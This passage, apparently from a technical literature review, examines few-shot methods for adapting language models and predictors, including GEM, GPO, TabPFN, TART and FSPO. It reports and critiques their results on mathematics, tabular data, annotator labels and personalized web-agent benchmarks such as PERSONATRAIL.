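For each prompt, GEM has the model write up to five answers with step-by-step reasoning and scores them by the model's own uncertainty. The measure is entropy, which is low when one next token is much more likely than the rest and high when many are about equally likely. The score for answer $a$ is

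$$S(a) = -H_{\text{final}}(a) + \lambda\,\bar H_{\text{top}}(a)$$

where $H_{\text{final}}$ is the entropy at the final answer, $\bar H_{\text{top}}$ is the average entropy at the most uncertain points of the reasoning, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The formula rewards answers that consider alternatives along the way and end with confidence. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

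The base model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the pairs came from a general collection of human preferences. On GSM8K, the model scored 40.1% after SFT on the preferred answers, 50.2% after DPO on the pairs and 55.6% after GEM. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the scores were 5.8%, 8.5% and 10.5%. Preference training beat SFT on mathematics here, unlike in Cai and colleagues' experiments. One difference is that people had compared the two answers in each of these pairs, whereas iterative DPO and DITTO assume that the demonstration is better.

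The results are less convincing than they look. The comparison leaves out the model's scores before training, so it can't show whether GEM improved the model's mathematics or only harmed it less than SFT did. GEM's score also doesn't check whether an answer is correct, and a model can be confident and wrong. The study is carelessly reported too. For example, the table for its medical test gives 72.5% for reinforcement learning with a reward model and 70.1% for DPO, but the two figures are swapped in the text.

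GEM's experiments with less data used as few as 500 pairs, but measured only how well the model predicted which of two answers people preferred. It agreed with them 63.0% of the time after 500 pairs and 75.7% after 3,000. Saeidi and colleagues found that DPO and its variants did best with 1,000 to 10,000 pairs and got worse with more. They tested conversation, with GPT-4 grading the replies, so their result is weak evidence about how much data mathematics needs.

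### From thousands of demonstrations to seven

All of these studies used far more than a handful of examples. Chen and colleagues tried SPIN on at least 14,000 conversations, and it did better as the number grew. Cai and colleagues used at least 40,000 demonstrations for each task. The results show which ways of using demonstrations can work on checkable tasks, but not how quickly the advantage over SFT shrinks as the number of demonstrations falls.

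SDFT seems the most promising of these methods for very small datasets. It doesn't require training a judge, and in-context learning works with a single example. The student also gets feedback on every token it writes, so seven demonstrations could supply a lot of training. However, the student might learn to solve those seven problems and little else.

Showing the teacher the same few demonstrations for every question, a small change to SDFT, might reduce this risk. Earlier work on context distillation, which Shenfeld and colleagues cite as a forerunner, did this. SDFT needs many demonstrations because its teacher sees a different one for each question. With the change, a person could supply seven demonstrations and a long list of questions without answers, and the student would practise on all of them. But the teacher would no longer see the answer to the current question, so it would answer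 better than the student only if the seven demonstrations helped it with new questions.

A few demonstrations are more likely to help with tool use than with mathematics. A model can learn the date format and required fields from seven correct calls to a company's booking software, and these conventions apply to every later request. It would learn little from seven solved equations that it needs to solve another.

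## Models trained to predict numbers and table entries from examples

GPO's design came from a model for making checkable predictions. Zhao and colleagues adapted its small transformer from the Transformer Neural Process, which Nguyen and Grover introduced in *Transformer Neural Processes* (2022) to predict unknown numbers from a few known ones. Grover also co-wrote the GPO paper.

### Predicting a curve from a few points

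Neural processes are models that learn to estimate a whole function from a few of its values. They train on many functions, and in each round the model receives one function's values at some points and predicts its values at others, with an uncertainty for each prediction. Earlier neural processes often fitted even their training data poorly. Nguyen and Grover's version is a transformer, so each prediction can draw directly on every known point. GPO takes its joined tokens, its mask and its omission of position encodings from this model.

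Nguyen and Grover tested three versions of their model. The first predicts the unknown values one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones. The second, which GPO follows, predicts each value independently. The third models the correlations between values. The first version was the most accurate on simple curves, but it took 337 seconds to make predictions that the second version made in less than three seconds.

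The training curves were random but smooth. The correlation between a curve's values at two points $x$ and $x'$ was

$$e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$$

with $\ell$ between 0.6 and 1. For $\ell = 0.8$, the correlation is 0.88 for points 0.4 apart and 0.01 for points 2.4 apart, so distant points reveal almost nothing about each other. Nguyen and Grover then tested the models on new smooth curves, on rougher ones, and on curves that repeat at regular intervals. The table shows log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to the true values.

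| Model | Smooth (as in training) | Rougher | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural process | 0.27 | 0.07 | −1.15 |
| Neural process with attention | 0.81 | 0.63 | −5.02 |
| Bootstrapping neural process | 0.38 | 0.18 | −0.96 |
| Bootstrapping neural process with attention | 0.82 | 0.66 | −3.09 |
| Transformer, independent predictions | 1.39 | 0.95 | −3.53 |
| Transformer, one after another | 1.63 | 1.21 | −2.26 |

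The transformers were clearly the best on smooth and rougher curves, but on repeating curves they did worse than the two simplest models. The independent version assigned the true values about one-thirteenth of the probability that the bootstrapping model did. Adding attention, which lets a prediction draw on individual known points, likewise improved the older models on the kind of curve they had trained on and made them worse on the unfamiliar kind. In a repeating curve, points one full period apart have the same value, but the models had learned from smooth curves that distant points are unrelated.

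A model can predict poorly and still choose well. In another test, the model had to find the best point of an unknown curve in as few trials as possible, and the transformers beat the older models even on repeating curves. They also did well at choosing among five actions with unknown rewards. The independent version lost 3.9% of the reward that random choice lost, compared with 19.2% for the best older model. A web agent also chooses among options, so it needs to rank the right element first but doesn't need an accurate probability for it.

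The transformers performed better under a milder change. The independent version was trained to complete partly hidden images from ten classes of handwritten characters. It scored 1.46 on new images from those classes and 1.31 on images from 37 classes not used in training.

### TabPFN: learning from artificial tables

TabPFN, a transformer described in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025), applies a closely related idea to tables by filling in missing values in a column. For example, a hospital's table might list patients' ages and test results but only some of their diagnoses. TabPFN takes in the complete and incomplete rows together and predicts the missing diagnoses in a single pass, without changing its weights. Nguyen and Grover note that the method behind TabPFN, which another team developed at the same time as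 theirs, makes the same kind of prediction as their independent version.

TabPFN learned to do this from about 100 million artificial tables. To make each one, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, feeds random numbers into it, and passes them through simple functions such as small neural networks and decision trees. It then picks some points in the network as the table's columns and another as the column to predict. During training, TabPFN predicted hidden entries in that column from the remaining rows.

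This training makes TabPFN approximate a Bayesian prediction. Write $D$ for the complete rows, $x$ for a new row, $y$ for its missing entry and $\phi$ for a rule that could have produced the table. The prediction is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_\phi p(y \mid x, \phi)\,p(\phi \mid D), \qquad p(\phi \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \phi)\,p(\phi)$$

where $p(\phi)$ is the share of artificial tables that follow rule $\phi$. Suppose that 90% of them follow rule A and 10% follow rule B, and that each row of a new table is four times as likely under B. After one row, the probability of B is 31%, and after three rows it is 88%. A rule that never occurs in training keeps a probability of zero however many rows the table has. A real network only approximates this formula and can partly adapt to unfamiliar rules, but the formula shows why the choice of training tables matters so much.

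### Results on real tables

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with at most 10,000 rows and 500 input columns. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst 0. On the 29 datasets where the missing entry was a category, TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, averaged 0.752, both with default settings. On the 28 where it was a number, the scores were 0.923 and 0.872. The rescaling can make small differences in accuracy look large. On the category datasets, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest older methods tuned for four hours.

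The limit on table size has risen with each main version. Large tables were impractical at first because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of rows (*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, 2026). Prior Labs, the developer, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that the latest version handles a million rows with up to 200 input columns. On TabArena, a set of 51 datasets, it beat each of three leading tree-based methods more than 80% of the time, even after tuning.

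*Beyond IID* (2026), which has several authors from Prior Labs, is a broader comparison on 142 datasets. Models like TabPFN clearly beat all conventional methods on half the datasets and matched the best of them on another fifth. They did worse on tables with more than 100,000 rows. This conflicts with Prior Labs' report, in which TabPFN-3 came first on 13 datasets of that size, though none had more than 200 input columns. In medicine, the title of another 2026 comparison gives its result: *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*.

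The models in *Beyond IID* also did worse when the test rows came from groups, such as hospitals or countries, that were absent from the complete rows. The way the benchmark prepared the grouped data put one version of TabPFN at a disadvantage, which may explain part of the drop. This test is also harder than GPO's, because GPO receives a few answers from each new group.

Each of these datasets has at least 100 complete rows, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models learn from a handful of examples. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) points out that such models depend heavily on the number of examples. They also don't use the meaning of the columns. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* argues that this matters most with only tens or hundreds of samples, when general knowledge has to make up for the lack of data. GPO's small transformer has the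 same weakness, since it could not use a description of a group.

### When the new task is unfamiliar

More examples don't always compensate for unsuitable training. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, analysed the type of network that TabPFN belongs to. As the number of examples grows, each one affects the predictions less, so the predictions become stable. They become correct only if the network relies mainly on examples close to the new case. The transformers in use at the time did not guarantee that, so their predictions could stabilise at a wrong answer.

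*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) describes another way these networks can fail. In common training data for them, the input columns carry information about the rule that produces the labels, so the networks learn to use the inputs as evidence about that rule. On a real table unlike any in training, their predictions may then follow a rule that fits the inputs well but the labels badly.

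Developers can sometimes fix such failures by widening the training data. TabPFN-2.5 did poorly on rapidly repeating patterns, much as Nguyen and Grover's models did on repeating curves. Prior Labs added better examples of these patterns to its artificial training tables, and TabPFN-3 predicts them well. Artificial tables take almost no work to make, but adding a new website to GPO's training data would require recorded tasks with known correct actions.

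### Tests on language-model embeddings

Two studies combine this kind of module with embeddings and factual labels, which is close to what GPO would need for web navigation. Zhao and colleagues cite the first, by Bhatia, Narayan and colleagues (2023), in *TART*, as a reason to expect embeddings to contain enough information. The TART module is a transformer trained only on artificial yes-or-no problems. Each problem has a hidden list of 16 random numbers, $w$. Each example is another such list, $x$, and its label is "yes" with probability

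$$\sigma(10\, x \cdot w)$$

where $x \cdot w$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The module has to infer from the labelled examples which combinations of numbers lead to "yes". Bhatia and colleagues then gave it embeddings of real texts, compressed to 16 numbers each, with no further training.

They tested the module on 14 labelling tasks, such as detecting spam, sorting news articles by topic and judging whether a film review was positive. It was on average 18.4 percentage points more accurate than few-shot prompting of the same language models, and only 3.1 points behind full fine-tuning. The models had at most 560 million parameters, and such small models are poor at learning from prompts, so the gain over prompting would probably be smaller with today's larger models.

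The study also tested whether the embeddings or the model's use of them limited few-shot prompting. A linear classifier trained on the embeddings closed up to 79% of the gap between prompting and fine-tuning. The embeddings therefore contained most of the information needed for the task, but the language model failed to use it.

Bhatia and colleagues also derive an approximate upper bound on the module's error:

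$$\text{error} \lesssim W(P_{\text{real}}, P_{\text{artificial}}) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}} + \text{training error}$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the real embedding tasks and the artificial ones, $C$ measures the module's complexity, and $n$ is the number of artificial problems. Generating more problems shrinks the second term but not the first, which can shrink only if the problems are more realistic.

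*TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which TabPFN classified embeddings of texts, images and sounds from 14 datasets. With five examples per class, it was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 78.7% for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. With 50 or more examples per class, it matched or beat the other methods. It did best when the embeddings had been compressed to between 8 and 32 numbers, and it almost never beat the other methods with full-size ones. Its probabilities were more reliable than the other methods' in most settings, but its training on artificial tables gave it no advantage in accuracy with the fewest examples.

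In a smaller comparison with 5 or 20 examples per class, accuracy was 67% from fine-tuning the embedding model alone, 71% from using TabPFN on the original embeddings, and 74% from using TabPFN on the fine-tuned embeddings. This suggests that GPO could also work better with embeddings adapted to the task.

### What GPO would look like in web navigation

Nobody appears to have built a version of GPO for websites, but most of the parts exist. With each website in the role of a survey group, it would work like this:

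1. For every recorded step on the training websites, a ranking model picks perhaps 50 candidate elements, including the correct one.
2. The base model turns each candidate, together with the instruction, the page and the earlier actions, into an embedding. The correct element gets a score of 1 and the others 0.
3. GPO's transformer trains as it did on the surveys, with one website per round and all the candidates for a step kept together.
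4. On a new website, a person's demonstration becomes the context. The transformer scores the candidates at each step, and the agent uses the one with the highest score.

A seven-step demonstration would supply 350 data points, seven of them with a score of 1. That is more context than GPO had in the surveys, but TabPFN routinely handles thousands of rows.

Training would need many websites. Zhao and colleagues found that GPO improved with more training groups, though they never had more than about 18. AdaptAgent's meta-learning used 73 websites, so training on many is feasible. But websites have few pages in common, and a transformer trained on shops and travel sites might do as badly on payroll software as Nguyen and Grover's models did on repeating curves. Automatically recreated websites could add variety at a lower cost than human recordings.

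The embeddings would need to change too. If the text for each candidate has 2,000 tokens and two buttons differ only in the last five, averaging over all the tokens, as GPO does, shrinks the difference between the buttons by a factor of 400. TART averages only over the tokens of the example being embedded and puts the other examples before it in the prompt. A similar method could work for a website, with the instruction and page first, the candidate last, and only the candidate's tokens averaged. The base model could still take the page into account when processing those tokens. But this helps only if the base model can identify which button fits the instruction, and that is probably much harder to recover from an embedding than a text's topic or tone.

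GPO's mask could also cause problems, since it prevents the transformer from comparing the candidates for a new step with one another. If two flights have identical "Select" buttons, each button's embedding must already show which flight it belongs to.

Even a perfect version of GPO could only rank the options it received. If those options came from WEPO's ranking model, GPO would get at most about 87% of steps right, because that model misses some of the correct elements. Many steps also require typed text, such as a city or a date, so the base model would have to propose complete actions for GPO to rank.

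It is also unclear how much GPO would learn from the demonstration, because a single model trained on all the sites could learn to match elements to instructions without one. The demonstration would mainly add the site's conventions, such as having to choose a branch office before the calendar appears. An experimenter could test this by giving GPO a demonstration from a different website and measuring how far its accuracy falls.

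## Predicting one person's ratings, labels and actions

The number of stars a particular customer will give a toaster is subjective, but a prediction of it can be checked once the customer gives the rating. The best guide to that rating may be the customer's earlier ratings. Tasks like this suit GPO better than web navigation does, because a few examples from the person supply information that general skill can't replace. Payroll software, by contrast, works the same way for everyone, so an agent can learn its conventions from anybody's demonstration.

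A model can still do well on such a task just by knowing what people usually answer. To show that personal examples help, it has to score higher with them than both a baseline that always guesses the most common answer and a model with no information about the person.

### GPO on choices between chatbot replies

When Ryan and colleagues used GPO to predict which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred, it did only a few points better than the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained ordinary reward models that had no information about the user. Depending on the base model, these were right 68.3 to 71.5% of the time on Chatbot Arena, 12 to 15 points above GPO, and 61.7 to 64.3% of the time on PRISM, 6 to 8 points above GPO.

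The comparison puts GPO at a disadvantage, because the ordinary reward models could train on all the available conversations, about 23,000 examples for Chatbot Arena and 43,500 for PRISM. GPO needs several choices from each user, and filtering left only 23 training users in Chatbot Arena and 280 in PRISM. But adding descriptions of each user to the ordinary reward models barely changed their accuracy either. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose from 71.5 to 72.2% with the largest base model and fell from 68.3 to 67.3% with the middle one, both well within the margin of error. Data on which replies people generally like improved predictions much more than information about the individual user did.

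GPO did better in a second test. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two answers to each user's question, one that met the user's personal criteria and one that avoided them. The table shows how often each predictor picked the answer that met the criteria.

| Predictor | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
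| Ordinary reward model, Llama-3.1-8B | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, no information about the user | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |

GPO leads by 7 to 9 points in two of the three subjects, which is encouraging, but the test has little to do with learning from a person's past choices. Each user has only one question, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt GPO to work without several choices per person. The users also didn't choose between the answers themselves.

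An answer's general quality was also a clue to whether it met the criteria. In society and culture, human raters scored the answers that met the criteria at 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others at 4.30. This may be why Gemini-3-Flash did so well without knowing anything about the user, though having written the answers may also have helped it.

GPO has since become a standard baseline for personalized reward models. *P-GenRM* (2026), which has a language model write out its evaluation of each reply, reports beating GPO and the other earlier methods on Ryan and colleagues' benchmark.

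### FSPO: training the language model on many users

GPO's small transformer can only predict choices. *FSPO* (Few-Shot Preference Optimization; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) also treats each person as a small task, but it trains the language model itself. Training puts several of a user's preference pairs in the prompt, then adjusts the model's weights to favor the reply that the same user preferred in another pair. After training on many users, the model can adapt to a new one from the pairs in its prompt, with no further training.

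The first stage of training is SFT on the preferred replies, with the user's other pairs in the prompt. The second stage usually uses IPO, a relative of DPO. With $\rho$ again standing for how much training has changed a reply's probability, the IPO loss for one pair is

$$\left(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The loss is zero when the gap between the two logarithms equals $1/(2\beta)$ and rises again if the gap grows further, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The trained model can write replies for a user and, like a model trained with DPO, judge which of two replies the user would prefer.

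Real preference data sorted by user are scarce, so Singh and colleagues had language models invent the users, write the replies and choose between them. The resulting dataset has about 1.38 million examples, covering reviews in a particular tone and length, explanations for people with different levels of education, and advice for 1,500 invented people.

These invented people are more consistent than real ones. Whenever a description left a choice open, GPT-4o picked a reply at random and added a detail to the description to justify the pick. In a sample of choices, this reduced the uncertainty from 0.64 to 0.13, where a coin toss is 0.69.

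### Judged replies and recorded choices

Most of FSPO's results are win rates. For the advice questions, GPT-4o used a description of the invented user to compare each method's reply with one from the original model, Llama 3.2 3B.

| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| SFT with the user's pairs in the prompt | 62.8% |
| Prompting with the user's pairs | 63.2% |
| IPO on all users together, no personal data | 72.4% |
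| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model, given the true description | 90.9% |

Singh and colleagues label the first row "GPO", but the score is for a language model trained to write preferred replies. That model doesn't use GPO's separate predictor, so its low score isn't evidence about GPO.

Much of FSPO's advantage over the original model may have come from learning what people in general prefer, since IPO without personal data won 72.4% of its comparisons. FSPO's win rate rose with the number of pairs from the user, from 65.7% with one pair to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, so it needed more than four pairs to exceed IPO's 72.4%. Even eight choices carry limited information, because a fixed set of eight pairs allows only $2^8 = 256$ patterns of answers, too few to tell 1,500 people apart.

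The human study used only advice questions. Fifty people labelled a fixed set of pairs and then compared replies to 11 new questions. They preferred FSPO to the original model 68.2% of the time, and to a model trained with SFT on varied replies 72.3% of the time. Neither of those models had preference training on FSPO's synthetic data, so the study doesn't show how much of the advantage came from personalization. A comparison with unpersonalized IPO would have shown this.

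Only one of FSPO's tests, on PRISM, used recorded human choices. In 82.8% of cases, FSPO correctly predicted which reply a user had preferred, compared with 61.7% for IPO without personal data and about 50% for guessing. This 21-point gain from personal examples is far larger than any in Ryan and colleagues' experiments with PRISM data.

Ryan and colleagues had kept only the pairs that were hard to judge, which probably explains part of the difference. Another possible explanation is overlap between the examples in the prompt and the test pairs. PRISM users rated several replies to the same message, so if the prompt shows that someone preferred reply A to B and B to C, the choice between A and C is obvious. Singh and colleagues' one-paragraph description of the test doesn't say whether they excluded such overlap. The result is promising, but it would be more convincing if the examples and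 the test pairs came from different conversations.

### Predicting how an annotator will label a text

Annotators' labels provide a cleaner test because each prediction can be checked against a recorded answer and the most common label is easy to calculate. In the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, teams predicted individual annotators' labels in four datasets. The annotators had judged whether an online exchange was ironic, how sarcastic a reply was (from 1 to 6), how close two questions were in meaning (from −5 to 5), and whether one sentence followed from another.

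The overall winners, Sorensen and Choi (2025), used a method that resembles both GPO and FSPO (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*). They started from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained it on more than 40 other datasets in which people's answers vary or the right answer is uncertain. They then fine-tuned it on the competition data, with each prompt containing a single annotator's labels, to train it to adapt to one person at a time. For each prediction, they put as many of the annotator's past labels into the prompt as would fit, an average of 16 for the irony dataset and 29 to 35 for the others.

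The table shows error rates for irony and entailment. For the two rating scales, it shows the average distance from the annotator's rating, apparently as a fraction of the scale's length. Lower numbers are better for both measures.

| Predictor | Irony | Sarcasm | Similar meaning | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.499 | 0.352 | 0.367 | 0.497 |
| Most common label | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
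| Original Gemma, many past labels | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Trained model, one past label | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Trained model, many past labels | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| Best other team | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.080 | 0.124 |

For irony, the winning system was right 71.1% of the time, only 2.7 points more than always guessing the most common label. The original model did worse than that guess even when given an annotator's past labels. Without fine-tuning on the competition's annotators, the system was right 68.4% of the time, the same as guessing the most common label. Giving it many past labels instead of one raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

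Past labels helped much more with rating similarity of meaning, probably because they show how an annotator uses the scale. One annotator gave −1 to a pair of questions that differed only in a company's name. Another annotator could agree that the companies differ and still choose −4. A model can't work out such a habit from the questions alone, but it can from a few examples of the annotator's labels. This dataset and the entailment one have only four annotators and 50 test items each, so small differences between methods on them mean little.

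Sorensen and Choi's comparison doesn't include a version without personal data. The version with one past label also had the annotator's demographic details. Removing the demographic details made little difference, raising the irony error from 0.289 to 0.295 and leaving the sarcasm score unchanged. The model had also trained on labels from the annotators it was tested on, so the competition doesn't show how well the method works for a new person, which GPO's test on survey participants did measure.

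The second-placed team also used in-context learning. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing which past labels to show the model and concluded that in-context learning can predict individual annotators' labels effectively.

These comparisons don't include DITTO, although labels would avoid its main problem with checkable tasks. As with bare clicks, a sample that matches the annotator's label would have no effect on training, and any other sample would be wrong about that annotator. But DITTO would treat a rating of 4 as no better than a 1 when the person gave a 5. It would also learn from only one person's labels, and the irony results suggest that data from other people are the most useful.

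### Prediction and writing with the same kind of data

The Language Model Personalization benchmark, LaMP, allows a more direct comparison between prediction and writing. In all its tasks, the model has access to records of what a person has written or chosen before. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) describes the six tasks with public data. In three, the model predicts a recorded choice: which of two papers a researcher would cite, which of 15 tags a user gave a film, or how many stars a customer gave a product. In the other three, it writes a headline, the title of a scholarly paper, or a paraphrase of a tweet. The average history for each task ranges from about 16 tweets to more than 180 product reviews.

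In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of choosing which records to put in the prompt. Their own method trains a small network to add one record at a time and stop when more would not help. Like GPO, it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The table compares their method with a simple keyword search, using Qwen3.5-9B. For the writing tasks, the score measures how many words the output shares with the person's real text.

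| Task | Measure | Keyword search | Trained selection | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Accuracy | 63.1% | 68.6% | 9% |
| Film tag | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.9% | 7% |
| Product rating | Average error, in stars | 0.317 | 0.269 | 15% |
| Headline | Word overlap | 19.0 | 19.9 | 5% |
| Paper title | Word overlap | 45.5 | 48.2 | 6% |
| Tweet | Word overlap | 49.3 | 53.0 | 8% |

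Better use of personal records helped at least as much with prediction as with writing. If these methods were suited only to open-ended text, we would expect prediction to benefit less. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, though, because a small change in word overlap may matter more or less than the same change in accuracy. The trained selection also beat the best competing method by less than two points on each task scored by accuracy or word overlap.

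Every method in this comparison uses the person's records, so the results show the benefit of choosing records well but not the benefit of having them. For citations, random guessing would be right half the time, and the 18.6-point lead over guessing comes from the records and the model's general knowledge together.

In the rating task, the input reveals even more about the answer. According to *PRISP* (2026), the model sees the text of the customer's review and predicts the star rating. A customer who writes that a toaster caught fire on the first day probably gave it one star, whatever their earlier ratings were. An average error of 0.27 stars is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned much about the customer.

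To separate personal information from general help, Liu and colleagues take a record that makes the correct answer more probable, replace it with a similar record from another user, and measure the gain again. Suppose a customer's old review of a kettle raises the log-probability of the correct rating by 0.5, and a stranger's review of a similar kettle raises it by 0.4. Then 0.4 of the gain comes from seeing any example of the task, and only 0.1 comes from knowing this customer. They use this difference to train the selection network, but the same replacement would be a good check on GPO. If another person's answers worked almost as well as context, GPO would be learning little about the individual.

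### Inferring a preference from someone's browsing

Web agents can face a similar problem when an instruction depends on the user's habits. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents on requests such as finding a book in the user's usual genre. The genre appears only in the user's browsing history, as repeated clicks and searches. The benchmark has 2,524 requests on 317 live websites. Some depend on the user's preferences, and others require finding a page the user visited on a particular occasion.

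The 200 users are synthetic. A language model gave each one a profile and a fixed set of preferences. An agent then browsed real websites as that user, usually showing each preference in five to eight sessions. These few relevant examples are scattered through the user's history, which averages 31 sessions for requests involving one website.

In one test, the model does no browsing and only has to name the preference, which a program compares with the recorded value. After reading the whole history, Qwen3.6-27B named the right preference 61.9% of the time for requests involving one website and 67.0% of the time for requests spanning several.

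Always choosing the most frequent item in the history was right only 6.9% and 13.2% of the time, because the most frequent clicks are on search buttons, menus and cookie notices. When the rule was applied only to the relevant sessions and the type of preference was specified, its accuracy rose to 86.0% and 77.6%. The main difficulty is therefore finding the relevant examples. GPO's experiments did not test this, since every context example was already a clean answer to a survey question.

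The full task also requires the agent to act on the preference. The table shows how many single-website preference requests each agent completed. Workflow memory stores reusable procedures from past sessions, and strategy memory stores general lessons from them. PACMEM, Yang and colleagues' method, stores summaries of individual sessions and descriptions of the user's habits.

| Model | No history | Workflow memory | Strategy memory | PACMEM |
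|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 32.3% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 21.6% | 26.0% | 58.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 1.9% | 32.1% | 46.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.0% | 28.0% | 46.5% | 53.6% |

The scores without history are close to zero because the instruction deliberately leaves out the user's preference. The agents could still use the websites, and Qwen without history reached a page that satisfied the general request 80.3% of the time, but it was almost never the right page for that user. Personal data made a much larger difference here than in the irony or chatbot tests, where a guess based on what most people think is often right.

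Agents sometimes need more than the raw examples. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen the raw history instead of PACMEM's summaries, its success rate on all preference requests fell from 42.5% to 28.4%. Performance also declined as histories grew longer. FSPO similarly improved when it wrote a description of the user before replying, so turning examples into an explicit statement of the preference may help with both writing and checkable tasks.

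The simulated users make the benchmark easier in one respect, because each has a single stable preference of each type, while real people change their minds, buy presents and share computers. Qwen3.6-27B also generated the histories on which it was later tested, and a language model judged part of each agent's success.

Even with these simplifications, identifying the preference wasn't always enough to complete the task. In 62 to 96% of PACMEM's failures, depending on the model, the agent already had adequate information from the user's history. A better predictor of preferences, such as a version of GPO for browsing histories, could do little to prevent those failures.
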